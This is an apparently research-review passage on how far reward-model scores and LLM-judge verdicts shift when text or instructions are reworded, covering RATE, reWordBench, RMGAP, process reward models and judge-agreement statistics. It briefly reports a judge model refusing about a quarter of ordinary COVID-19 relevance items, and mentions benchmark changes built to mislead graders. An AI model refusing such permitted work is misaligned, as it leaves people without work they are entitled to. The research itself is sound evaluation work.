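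The shift is therefore worth measuring each time, by averaging the paraphrase's score minus the original's. If the average clearly differs from zero, the target edits should be compared with paraphrases instead of originals. Comparing two paraphrases of the same text shows the spread due to wording without the average shift, because both have been through the rewriter.

A measure that ignores the direction of change will hide this problem. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for making reward models less reliant on superficial cues, rewrites the preferred response in a pair to neutralise features such as formatting, verbosity or tone. It then takes the absolute change in that response's reward lead over the rejected one. The result is the same whether the lead drops by 0.5 on every pair or swings randomly by 0.5 in both directions, but in a paraphrase baseline the steady drop would be a bias to correct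 and the random swings would be noise.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues designed RATE, the double-rewriting method that gave the right answer in the film-review example, to remove the rewriter's average shift. Its starting point is a definition of the rewriter's error. Let y(w) be an ideal version of response y that differs from it at most in the attribute of interest, where w = 1 means that the attribute is present and w = 0 that it is absent. Let Re(y, w) be what the rewriter actually produces. The error in the reward for prompt x is

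$$\varepsilon_w = R(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,w)) - R(x, y(w))$$

Nobody can measure this directly, because nobody has the ideal version. But if the error is the same on average in both directions, it will cancel out when both texts in the comparison have been through the rewriter. For a response that has the attribute, RATE removes the attribute, adds it back, and takes

$$R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

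For a response without the attribute, it adds the attribute first and then removes it. The estimate is the average of these differences.

The proof formalizes the two conditions mentioned earlier: equal side effects in both directions and an additive effect on the score. Here ξ denotes the features that the rewriter might disturb, such as typos and layout.

- The rewriter leaves ξ in a state drawn from the same distribution whether it is adding the attribute or removing it.
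- The reward is a sum of two parts, one that depends on the attribute and on things the rewriter never touches, such as the topic, and another, g(ξ), that depends only on the disturbed features (and the prompt).

Write ξ₀ for the state of these features in the original, ξ₁ for their state after one rewrite and ξ₂ for their state after two. For a response that has the attribute, the two possible comparisons give

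$$\text{original} - \text{rewrite} = \text{true effect} + g(\xi_0) - g(\xi_1)$$

$$\text{second rewrite} - \text{first rewrite} = \text{true effect} + g(\xi_2) - g(\xi_1)$$

Since ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, the last two terms of the second line average to zero. In the first line they don't, because the original still has its typos. The differences in the second line are somewhat noisier, because each contains two random rewrites instead of one. Using more items will reduce that noise, but it would not reduce the bias in the first line.

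An example from the paper shows how much this can matter. A rough, mostly uncapitalised answer about video games scored 0.117 on the reward model ArmoRM. When GPT-4o lengthened it, the score rose to 0.155, and when GPT-4o shortened the result, the score fell only to 0.147. Length seems to add 0.038 if the longer version is compared with the original, but only 0.007 if it is compared with the second rewrite. Across the eight randomly chosen answers that Reber and colleagues print from this test, the apparent effect of length averages 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are far too few for an estimate, but the difference is in line with their larger results.

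They tested the method in three settings where they could control the data:

- In the film reviews, RATE's estimate for starting with a vowel stayed near zero however many typos they planted, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative.
- They measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should be about zero. Both rewriting methods came close, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted as they made long reviews more likely to be positive.
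- They measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores while making helpful responses more likely to be complex. RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant, whereas a plain comparison of helpful and unhelpful responses gave a growing effect.

On several leading reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of plain comparisons. One of the models had been designed to reduce length bias, and its improvement was smaller when measured with RATE than with the plain comparison.

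These results are good evidence that single rewrites can mislead, but weaker evidence that RATE correctly estimates the size of a real effect. In both tests where the true effect was roughly known, it was zero, and typo correction fits the two assumptions unusually well. RATE also measures the attribute's effect in texts that have been through the rewriter. If a reward model rewards politeness more in a sloppy answer than in a polished one, the second assumption fails and the estimate will apply mainly to polished answers.

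Some attributes can't be added and removed cleanly. When GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to be positive, then rewrote that version to be negative, the final question was about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". GPT-4o also sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it, until Reber and colleagues told it not to. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them only about $60.

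More recent work treats rewrite errors differently. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of LLM judges, separates accidental changes to the quality being judged from other unintended changes and from the judge's own noise. RATE's error model has no term for accidental changes to that quality, since it assumes that the rewriter sets the attribute correctly and leaves the topic and similar features alone. *VoirDire* allows imperfect rewrites as long as these errors stay small compared with the intended change. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to prevent side effects instead of cancelling them, by first checking whether an attribute applies to a response and then directing the edit to the relevant passage. This approach could be combined with RATE, which would have less to correct if the rewrites were more precise.

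### How many rewrites, and which way mistakes push the verdict

The right number of rewrites depends on the claim. For an average over hundreds of responses, one paraphrase each can be enough, as in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. Two are better because they can be compared with each other, as described above. It helps to generate extra candidates and discard the bad ones. People rejected 38% of DeepSeek's synonym rewrites, but 98% of the original sentences had at least one acceptable version among up to five candidates.

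A claim about a single response needs many more paraphrases. If a target edit has no more effect than a paraphrase, the chance that it moves the score more than any of k paraphrases does is 1/(k + 1). Getting this chance down to 5% takes 19 paraphrases.

For a judge's instruction, the number of wordings matters more than the number of items, because each wording can shift all the verdicts together. Five wordings is a reasonable minimum but may still leave many verdicts undecided. Subasic and colleagues found that on rating scales with more than two options, no rating had a majority across the five wordings in 41% of cases.

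Paraphrases that change the meaning usually raise the baseline, so an effect that still exceeds it is more credible. If the paraphrases change too little, the baseline falls and ordinary wording noise can be mistaken for an effect. When Yang and colleagues could not find a paraphrase to match a large edit, they always chose one that changed too little. This strengthens their finding that most edits did not exceed the baseline, and slightly weakens their one positive result, for expressive language on the smaller model.

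The baseline can also come out too low because of how researchers handle failed rewrites. Chataigner and colleagues keep the original sentence when no paraphrase passes their filters, and *DynaCF* sets the sensitivity to zero when it has no valid variant. Both choices are reasonable for their own purposes, but in a baseline they would count every text that is hard to paraphrase as perfectly stable. It is safer to drop these items from both sides of the comparison. If there is doubt about the remaining paraphrases, researchers can run the comparison once with all of them and once with only those that human raters approved. If a conclusion holds in only one run, it depends on the quality of the paraphrases, and more human checking would help more than adding items.

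## How far reward model scores move when text is reworded

Most published measurements of wording noise in reward models report how much rewording the response pairs lowers ranking accuracy. Leading models from late 2024 lost roughly 8 to 16 points. Much less data exists on how far the scores themselves move, though this is usually more important for judging a target edit.

### Reworded pairs in reWordBench

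The most detailed source is reWordBench, which Wu and colleagues published in March 2025. They altered the response pairs of RewardBench, the predecessor of *REWARDBENCH 2*, in 28 ways and tested ten of the best reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard of 2 December 2024. Seven are classifiers, which score each response separately. The other three are generative models that read both responses and pick the better one.

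Only some of the 28 changes are ordinary rewording. Ten imitate noise that might occur in real use, including paraphrases, typos and speech-recognition errors. Nine insert the text into fixed templates, and nine target mathematics, code or safety. Several changes in the last two groups are designed to mislead the grader, and they often push accuracy below the 50% expected from random guessing. Those results matter for security, but they make an average over all 28 changes a poor estimate of wording noise.

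The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the ten models under three of the natural changes. Llama-3-70B wrote the paraphrases. Back-translation translated the text into Spanish and back into English five times. The typos replaced one letter in 30% of the words with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard.

| Reward model | Original | Paraphrase | Back-translation | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
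| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 90 | 76 | 76 | 84 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 91 | 75 | 75 | 87 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 85 | 73 | 73 | 84 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 75 | 65 | 70 | 81 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 88 | 80 | 74 | 82 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 83 | 68 | 70 | 66 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B (generative) | 92 | 82 | 79 | 90 |

Fluent paraphrases hurt six of the seven models more than typos did, possibly because a typo leaves most of the original words in place, while a paraphraser rewrites both responses in its own style. If a reward model had partly relied on the style of the better response, paraphrasing would remove that clue. Larger models were not much more robust, as the 27-billion-parameter model was hurt about as much as the one with 3 billion.

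The drop in accuracy is smaller than the flip rate whenever some verdicts change from wrong to right. When accuracy falls from 90% to 76%, at least 14% of the verdicts must have changed. The figure could be as high as 34%, if the 10% that were wrong all became right and another 24% became wrong. QRM's accuracy rose by 6 points with typos, so at least 6% of its verdicts changed.

Bad paraphrases may explain some of the loss, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand and acknowledge that the paraphrases are not guaranteed to be equivalent to the originals. If paraphrasing erased the difference in quality in some pairs, so that the model could only guess on those, this would have to happen in 35% of pairs to bring accuracy from 90% down to 76%. If paraphrasing instead reversed which response was better, about 18% would be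 enough. Neither figure seems likely for a strong paraphraser told to keep the meaning exactly the same, though bad paraphrases could easily account for a few points of the drop.

Rewording can change which reward model is more accurate. Before paraphrasing, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B led InternLM2-20B-Reward by 3 points, and afterwards it trailed by 5. Of the seven classifiers, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. Four of the classifiers started within about a point of each other on the full benchmark, so a small disturbance could reorder them. The changes in rank are still a good reason not to choose between reward models on a lead of a point or two.

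### The size of the loss depends on the subject

Wu and colleagues also trained reward models of their own, including a standard one that served as the comparison for a version made to resist rewording. Paraphrasing lowered the standard model's accuracy by different amounts in RewardBench's four categories:

| Category | Original accuracy | Points lost to paraphrase | Points lost to the other changes |
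|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Chat Hard (subtle differences) | 70.6% | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning (code and mathematics) | 86.6% | 4.9 | 21.9 |

Safety is the only category in which paraphrasing did more harm than the average of the other changes. The training data contained no dedicated safety examples, so the model may have relied on a few stock refusal phrases that the paraphraser replaced. The paraphraser may also have toned down harmful responses or declined to reword them, which would change their meaning. The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The Reasoning figure is harder to interpret because, according to the paper's list of changes, paraphrasing was not applied to mathematics or code. It is safer not to use the 4.9 as a baseline for either.

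The clearest result for mathematics comes from changing the format of the final answer. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct response always puts its final answer in a box, while the incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the reasoning. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, while InternLM2-20B-Reward's rose by a point.

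Part of Skywork's original 95% therefore came from detecting the box. This wording shift is shared across the pairs, so testing more pairs of the same kind would not have corrected the result.

### Rankings can hold while scores move

The disadvantage of measuring rankings, as Wu and colleagues mainly do, is that a ranking can survive very large changes in score. In this invented example, someone rewords both answers to a question:

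| Version | Better answer | Worse answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Reworded | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The ranking is correct on both lines, so ranking accuracy stays at 100%. But the better answer's score drops by 2.8 points, and its lead over the other answer shrinks by nine tenths. By the Bradley-Terry formula, its chance of winning falls from 95% to 57%.

How often noise reverses a ranking depends on how large the gap was to begin with. Suppose the original gap is m, and rewording adds independent, bell-shaped noise with standard deviation s to each of the two scores. The noise in the gap then has standard deviation s√2, and

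$$P(\text{order reverses}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With s = 1 and a gap of 3, the order reverses in 1.7% of cases. With the same noise and a gap of 0.3, it reverses in 42%. A benchmark made up of easy pairs could therefore show almost no loss of accuracy for a reward model whose wording noise is three times as large as the 0.3 politeness effect in the kettle example. For the same reason, nobody can work out the wording noise in a score from a drop in accuracy without knowing the gaps.

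An appendix to reWordBench charts the scores of the chosen and rejected responses before and after each change. Some changes move the scores drastically while hardly affecting accuracy, so Wu and colleagues describe their accuracy results as a "lower bound" on the effect of brittleness. They add that unstable scores could destabilise training, which uses the scores and not just their order.

The appendix is less useful for setting a baseline because it contains only charts, without means or standard deviations. Wu and colleagues also passed any score outside the range 0 to 1 through the logistic function to make the models comparable, which can distort the comparison. A fall from 1 to −1 becomes a fall from 0.73 to 0.27, but an equal fall from 10 to 8 becomes a fall of less than 0.001. Since the offset of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, a model could look stable in these charts only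 because its scores happen to be high. Dividing the changes by the standard deviation of the model's scores across answers to the same prompt would avoid this.

*REWARDBENCH 2*, by Malik and colleagues, includes a small test of raw scores. Its 102 "Ties" questions each have several equally correct answers, such as "red" and "green" for a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The leading models' results range from about 61 to 88 out of 100. The same test would work with several wordings of one correct answer instead of different correct answers, and it would then show whether wording affects a model's scores more than correctness does.

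### Where the score comes from

The way in which a model computes its reward also affects how it reacts to rewording. The usual design, an explicit reward model, adds a small scoring layer to a language model's internal representation of the text. An implicit reward model has no scoring layer. It compares the probability that a trained language model π gives a response with the probability that it had under a reference model, usually the same model before training:

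$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where β is a fixed constant. This score is convenient because any language model trained directly on preferences provides it. But it depends on the probability of each particular word, so one would expect it to be more sensitive to wording.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of rewording in a deliberately simple setting. They trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four wordings of each. Both types were 100% accurate on those wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, but the implicit models fell to about 2%, so they nearly always preferred the wrong response. According to the paper's analysis, this can happen because raising the probability of one wording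 can lower the probability of another with the same meaning.

In a more realistic test, the difference was much smaller. Razin and colleagues trained both types on ordinary chat preferences, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 then paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. Averaged over the three versions, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 66.5% for the explicit models and from 64.6% to 60.2% for the implicit ones. The explicit models lost more points but remained more accurate. The collapse to 2% was probably due largely to training on only eight responses, so a similar drop shouldn't be expected in every implicit reward model. The explicit models' loss of nearly 9 points is close to the reWordBench results, though translation is a larger change than most people would call rewording.

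### Reworded prompts, and what is missing for newer models

Most of these tests reword the responses, or the responses and the prompt together. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) rewords only the prompt. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles, for example a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation for teenagers. Each response has a prompt written to make it the best choice, plus two paraphrases of that prompt. A model is consistent if it ranks the four responses in the same order under all three wordings.

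Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, from a family of reward models released in 2025, was the most accurate of the 24 systems on pairs. It chose the intended response in 70.0% of pairs but ranked the four responses in the same order across all three wordings in only 58.0% of cases. This consistency measure is strict, since four responses have 24 possible orders and a single swap counts as a failure. Random rankings would agree across all three wordings about once in 576 attempts. The four responses are also all acceptable answers, so many of their scores may be close. The 42% failure rate is therefore better evidence of how the model chooses among similar answers, as best-of-n selection often requires, than of how well it tells good answers from bad ones.

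*RMGAP* also shows that accuracy is a poor guide to stability. Qwen3-235B, a large language model told to rank all four responses at once, got 69.8% of pairs right, almost as many as the Skywork model, but its ranking stayed the same in only 16.3% of cases. Some of this instability comes from the order of the responses rather than the prompt's wording, because Zhou and Li shuffled them before each ranking to avoid favouring any position. The Skywork model scored each response separately, so order could not affect its scores.

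Rankings are the right thing to measure when prompts are reworded, because a reward model's offset can differ between wordings. For reworded responses, raw scores would be more informative, but there is little evidence on newer models. *RMGAP* covers a 2025 family but reports no changes in raw scores. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) repeated reWordBench, but on research models built for that paper from Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. The reWordBench figures for widely used general-purpose reward models come from the December 2024 leaderboard, and there appear to be no published standard deviations for the score changes that reworded responses cause in their 2025 and 2026 successors.

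### The same robot, a different description of the goal

In robotics, a reward often has a natural scale, so changes in the raw score are easier to interpret. Some researchers use vision-language models, which process images as well as text, to judge a robot's progress towards a goal. The model receives a recording of the robot and a description of the goal, such as "put the cup on the shelf". Rewording the description as "place the cup on the shelf" doesn't change how much progress the robot has made.

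Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested whether reward model scores stay consistent when a goal is reworded. Their benchmark, published in September 2026, contains 2,390 recordings of real robots with known progress and 21,673 verified paraphrases of the goals, or about nine per recording. Some paraphrases change individual words, some change the sentence structure, and others switch between describing the action and describing the desired result.

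Rewording the goal substantially changed the predicted progress, and in some cases changed the verdict from success to failure, even though the recording was identical. This happened with both proprietary and open models, and the effect grew as the paraphrases moved further from the original. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce it. Reward models trained specifically on robot recordings were much more stable, which suggests that scoring robots from a written goal is not inherently unstable.

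This result is also harder to dismiss than a shift in an ordinary reward model's scores, because those scores have an arbitrary offset, while a robot's progress has a correct value. If a system stops the robot once the score passes a threshold, a shift in the score will change how the system acts. If a laboratory uses one description of the goal throughout an experiment, every recording could have the same shift, so rescoring the recordings with several descriptions is worthwhile.

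### Graders that barely react to rewording

The main evidence that a grader can be insensitive to wording comes from process reward models, which score a solution step by step. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) studied two such models for mathematics, each with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o altered the solutions. Some changes left the reasoning intact, while others damaged it or separated it from its question. The table shows the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1, with the standard deviation in brackets.

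| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Made wordier | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Made more concise | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

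Rephrasing had almost no effect on either model. The response to damaged reasoning was much less reliable. Skywork's score fell by an average of only 0.15 when a solution contained a false assumption. Qwen's average fall was much larger, but the individual results formed two groups: many solutions lost nearly their whole score, while a substantial number lost almost nothing. (Tiwari and colleagues also paired solutions with the wrong question, but their text and their summary table disagree about which model noticed.)

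The stability is probably real, but there are two reasons to think the table overstates it. The first is the scale, because when a model is almost certain that a solution is correct, its score can change very little even if its confidence changes a lot. A one-point fall in log-odds, from 5 to 4, lowers the score only from 0.993 to 0.982. An ordinary reward model reports something closer to the log-odds, so its scores would show the whole change.

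The other reason is how the researchers checked their paraphrases. An automatic test covered all of them, but people inspected only those that had moved the score by more than 0.5, and dropped any with confounding faults. A faulty paraphrase that didn't change the score would have stayed in. Removing even a few large changes can noticeably reduce the measured spread. If half a percent of the paraphrases had moved the score by 0.6, leaving them out would reduce a standard deviation of about 0.05 to 0.03. Having people inspect a random sample would have avoided this.

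Larger changes in presentation do move such scores. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions. Adding steps that only restated or checked earlier ones raised the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, one of the two models in the table, by more than 10% on 47.6% of the solutions. The change of −0.01 for wordier solutions came from a different test, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Tiwari and colleagues lengthened existing steps instead of adding new ones, and they used the lowest step score as Qwen's score for the whole solution. An extra step can't raise that minimum unless it also raises the scores of other steps.

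It can easily raise an average. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, and someone adds m steps with an average score of r_new, while the scores of the original steps stay the same, the overall average changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(r_{\text{new}} - \bar r)$$

Adding two harmless steps that score 0.9 to six steps that average 0.6 raises the average by 0.075, or 12.5%. Percentages also exaggerate small changes in low scores, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts as 20%. Shihab and colleagues had planted errors in about half of their solutions, so low starting scores may have been common. Still, the contrast shows that a baseline from rephrased sentences can't be used to judge score differences between solutions with different numbers of steps.

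### A stable score can still be wrong

Wording noise does make a score less informative. Shihab and colleagues derive by how much, under the assumption that the noise has nothing to do with correctness or with the original score. If ρ is the correlation between score and correctness, σ_S the standard deviation of the original scores and σ_η that of the noise, then the correlation after rewording is

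$$\rho' = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_\eta^2}}$$

Noise half as large as the spread of the scores lowers the correlation by about 11%, and noise equal to the spread lowers it by 29%. When Shihab and colleagues reordered solution steps whose order shouldn't matter, the correlation between correctness and the scores from Math-Shepherd, an older process reward model, fell from 0.38 to about 0.23. By the same calculation, noise would have to be 1.3 times as large as the spread of the original scores to cause that drop. However, some of the drop may reflect reordered solutions that really were invalid. Annotators judged 11.3% of a sample invalid, and the researchers removed the ones they had identified, but others may remain.

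If the noise is zero, the formula gives ρ′ = ρ, so the correlation is unchanged, even if it was close to zero. A model could give higher scores to longer solutions regardless of correctness, and its scores would not change under any paraphrase that kept the length the same. Low wording noise makes it easier to establish that a score difference is real, but the difference may still have nothing to do with quality.

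Qwen's average score fell by only 0.07 when Tiwari and colleagues removed the problem that the solution was meant to solve. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports similar stability in other reward models for reasoning, whose rankings changed little without the question but a lot when steps were missing. These models seem to judge largely whether a solution is coherent. Coherence is often a good sign of correctness, but a solution to a different problem can also be coherent.

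It therefore helps to include some edits that should change the score along with the paraphrases. For Skywork's process reward model, score changes from rephrasing have a standard deviation of 0.05, while a false assumption lowers the score by 0.15 on average. Over a few hundred solutions, that drop would stand out clearly from the wording noise. But the drop has a standard deviation of 0.30, so the score of a single solution may hardly fall at all, and anyone using the model to catch such errors would miss many of them.

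## How far LLM judges move when their instructions are reworded

A test of 25 LLM judges compared rewording the instruction with rerunning the same instruction. Rewording changed about 3 to 6 more verdicts per hundred than rerunning did when the judge had two options, and 18 more when it gave a rating from 1 to 5. A second study reports much lower agreement between wordings, but much of that gap comes from the statistic it uses.

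### Two wordings and a rerun

The 880 items of Bellibatlu and colleagues, which people had already labelled, cover four tasks:

- Factuality: is this statement correct? (250 items)
- Coherence: how well does this summary hold together, from 1 to 5? (250 items)
- Relevance: which of two passages better answers a query? (250 items)
- Preference: which of two chatbot responses is better? (130 items)

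Each judge receives each item four times, twice under each of two wordings of the instruction. The instructions are a sentence or two long. For coherence, one begins "Rate the coherence of this text" and another uses the question "How coherent is the following text?" The researchers measure how often the judge gives the same answer when the wording is repeated and how often it does when the wording changes, and report the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave the same coherence rating on 99.8% of reruns but on only 79.2% of items after rewording, a drop of about 20.6 percentage points.

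| Task | Judges | Average loss of agreement | Standard error | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 0.181 | 0.026 | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | 0.057 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | 0.045 | 0.012 | No |
| Relevance | 24 | 0.034 | 0.010 | No |

These averages leave out judges that agreed with themselves on fewer than 90% of reruns, because an inconsistent judge has less agreement left to lose. Including them lowers the coherence loss to 0.158 and barely changes the other averages.

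The standard errors are calculated with the judges grouped by the company that trained them, because models from one company share training data and methods and so are not independent evidence. Seven of the 25 judges, for example, are Qwen models from Alibaba. All four losses differ clearly from zero, but Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a loss below 0.02 as too small to matter in practice. With the judges grouped, only the losses for coherence and factuality are clearly above 0.02. If every judge counted as independent, all four would be.

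The researchers chose the 0.02 threshold by judgement, after seeing the first judge's results. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would pass. These losses also count changes in either direction, so a loss of 0.045 on preference could leave a win rate unchanged.

Judges varied widely around these averages. On coherence, the loss ranged from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 0.298, so newer models may be steadier, but Llama 4 Scout lost 0.330, almost as much as the much older Llama 3.1 8B. Size did not clearly predict the loss either. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 0.060, 0.042 and 0.044 on factuality, and 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036 on relevance. All three were consistent enough to compare on only those two tasks, so this is thin evidence that size makes no difference. The variation is still a good reason to measure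 the judge one actually uses, and to run it the same way, since Haiku's losses were smaller inside an agent harness than through a direct connection.

Rewording can also change whether the judge gives a usable answer. The relevance items concern COVID-19, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the requests. Of the answers it gave, 33% were unreadable in one arm of the test and 12% in the other, possibly because some wordings don't require a single-letter answer. Its apparent loss of 0.158 therefore mostly reflects output format, and Bellibatlu and colleagues don't treat it as evidence about wording. Anyone who rewords an instruction should count refusals and unreadable answers separately from changed verdicts.

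### Why ratings change more than choices

A judge with five possible answers can be inconsistent in more ways than a judge with two. To measure this effect, Bellibatlu and colleagues merged ratings of 1 to 3 into "low" and ratings of 4 and 5 into "high". The coherence loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, so about 59% of it came from having five ratings instead of two, though a different cut-off would give a different percentage. The remaining loss is about 1.3 times the loss on factuality, down from three times.

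Most of the changes were by a single point. Changes that small should have little effect on an average over many summaries, provided they don't mostly go the same way, but whether a single summary gets a 3 or a 4 may depend on how the question is phrased.

Two-option tasks, like flip rates, miss changes in confidence that leave the verdict the same. This may partly explain why the losses on relevance and preference are small.

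The judges were also least accurate on coherence. Only six of the 25 matched the human experts' ratings on at least 40% of the summaries. The best judge matched on 45.2%, and a judge that always answered 4 would have matched on 34.8%. Rewording the instructions is probably more likely to change a judge's rating when several ratings are about equally likely.

### Five wordings and much lower agreement

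Subasic and colleagues tested a wider range of judging tasks. They combined 12 datasets with several kinds of judge prompt to get 33 set-ups, and ran each with five models and five wordings, for a total of 825 conditions. Their main statistic is Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. They treat each wording as a rater.

Five identical runs at a temperature close to zero (temperature controls how random a model's output is) gave a kappa of 0.89. The average kappa across the five wordings was 0.40.

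| Judging task | Scale | Average kappa | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: interesting | Yes/no | 0.39 | 0.15–0.55 |
| Dialogue: specific | Yes/no | 0.39 | 0.23–0.55 |
| Dialogue: understandable | Yes/no | 0.31 | 0.15–0.60 |
| Dialogue: overall quality | Yes/no | 0.26 | 0.16–0.41 |
| Answer is correct | 1–5 | 0.47 | 0.20–0.85 |
| Answer follows from the evidence | 1–5 | 0.69 | 0.55–0.90 |
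| Same content as a reference | 1–5 | 0.39 | 0.23–0.54 |
| General response quality | 1–10 | 0.28 | 0.20–0.42 |

The text of the paper also gives an overall kappa of 0.24, with 0.21 for yes/no tasks and 0.28 for the rest. These can't be averages of the values in the table, where even the lowest yes/no task has 0.26. They probably include disagreement between models as well as between wordings. The text reports identical judgments on only 32% of yes/no items, but it also says the original wording matched the most common of the five verdicts 94.7% of the time. If the other wordings matched it as often, all five would agree on at least 73% of items, so something other than wording must have lowered the figure to 32%. The 0.40 figure is a better measure of the effect of wording alone.

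Agreement between identical runs depends heavily on temperature. At 0.7, their kappa was only 0.39, about the same as across the five wordings at near-zero temperature. A judge at 0.7 could therefore be just as inconsistent without any rewording.

Subasic and colleagues also argue that newer models have the same problem, but their evidence is weak. They compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 and found a kappa of 0.82 on objective tasks and 0.25 on summarisation. These kappas measure how much the two models agree with each other, and each model could be perfectly stable under rewording and still disagree with the other about summaries.

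### People given the same rewordings

Subasic and colleagues also hired ten annotators to rate 650 items, using the same rewordings of the instructions as the LLM judges. At least three people rated each item, and nobody saw the same item twice in a row. The annotators' Fleiss' kappa was 0.80, twice the judges' average.

The comparison disadvantages people in one way, because their figure includes disagreement between individuals, whereas each judge's figure compares one model with itself. People therefore seem considerably steadier than these judges, but how much steadier is uncertain. Other agreement statistics for the same human ratings are as low as 0.63, and kappa also depends on which items people rate.

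### How both studies can be right

A loss of 0.057 sounds minor and a kappa of 0.40 sounds alarming, but the two can describe similar behaviour. Kappa corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each verdict occurs. In the factuality test by Bellibatlu and colleagues, the median judge gave the same verdict under both wordings on about 90% of statements. Half of the statements are true, and most judges answered "yes" about half the time, so p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.8. Now suppose that 90% of the verdicts are "yes". Chance agreement rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the same 90% raw agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44.

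The yes/no tasks of Subasic and colleagues look like the second case. If each wording matches the most common verdict 94.7% of the time, any two wordings agree on at least 89% of items. The average kappa for these tasks is 0.34, which fits that level of agreement if about nine in ten verdicts are the same answer, whether yes or no.

Researchers can use raw agreement to estimate how many verdicts will change, so it is the natural statistic to compare with a flip rate. Kappa better shows whether the verdicts still carry information. If nearly every response is understandable, the few "no" verdicts are the interesting ones, and a low kappa means that rewording often changes which responses get them.

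Using five wordings instead of two lowers the share of items whose verdict never changes. If each wording departs from the usual verdict on a random 5% of items, two wordings agree on about 90% of items and all five agree on about 77%. Adding wordings doesn't in itself lower Fleiss' kappa, because kappa averages agreement over pairs of wordings.

The two studies also differ in their wordings and items. Bellibatlu and colleagues use near-identical one-line requests, while Subasic and colleagues' rewordings can also change the judge's assigned role, the layout of the criteria and the strictness of the output format. Many of the items in the first study are clear-cut. Each relevance item pairs a fully relevant passage with one that a human assessor rejected, and each preference item has a clear majority of human votes. Verdicts on close calls are easier to change. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found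 that the second instruction made verdicts less consistent, particularly on questions that were already borderline.

The choice of models seems to matter less. Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, which gave the same factuality verdict on 95% of statements in one and had an average kappa of 0.34 in the other.

### Typos, synonyms and model size

Even small edits to an instruction can affect a judge. Choi and colleagues tested seven judges on text and images, limiting their edits to typos, line breaks and synonyms. For each version of a prompt, they estimated how much items with the same rating differed in underlying quality. They calculated how much this spread varied between versions, as a share of its average, and accepted a variation of up to 10%. They also required at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality to reflect real differences instead of measurement error.

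No judge passed on every criterion, and passing on one did little to predict passing on another. On summaries, GPT-4o's variation was 6% for fluency and 29% for coherence, while GPT-4o-mini's was 60% for fluency and 6% for coherence. On images, every judge failed every criterion, with variation between 16% and 132%. More detailed instructions often reduced variation. GPT-4o's variation on the naturalness of dialogue fell from 28% to 10%, though Llama 4 Scout's rose from 33% to 44%.

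These percentages are rough because they come from only four versions of each prompt, and they can't be converted into a change in rating. They are more useful for finding weak criteria than for setting a baseline.

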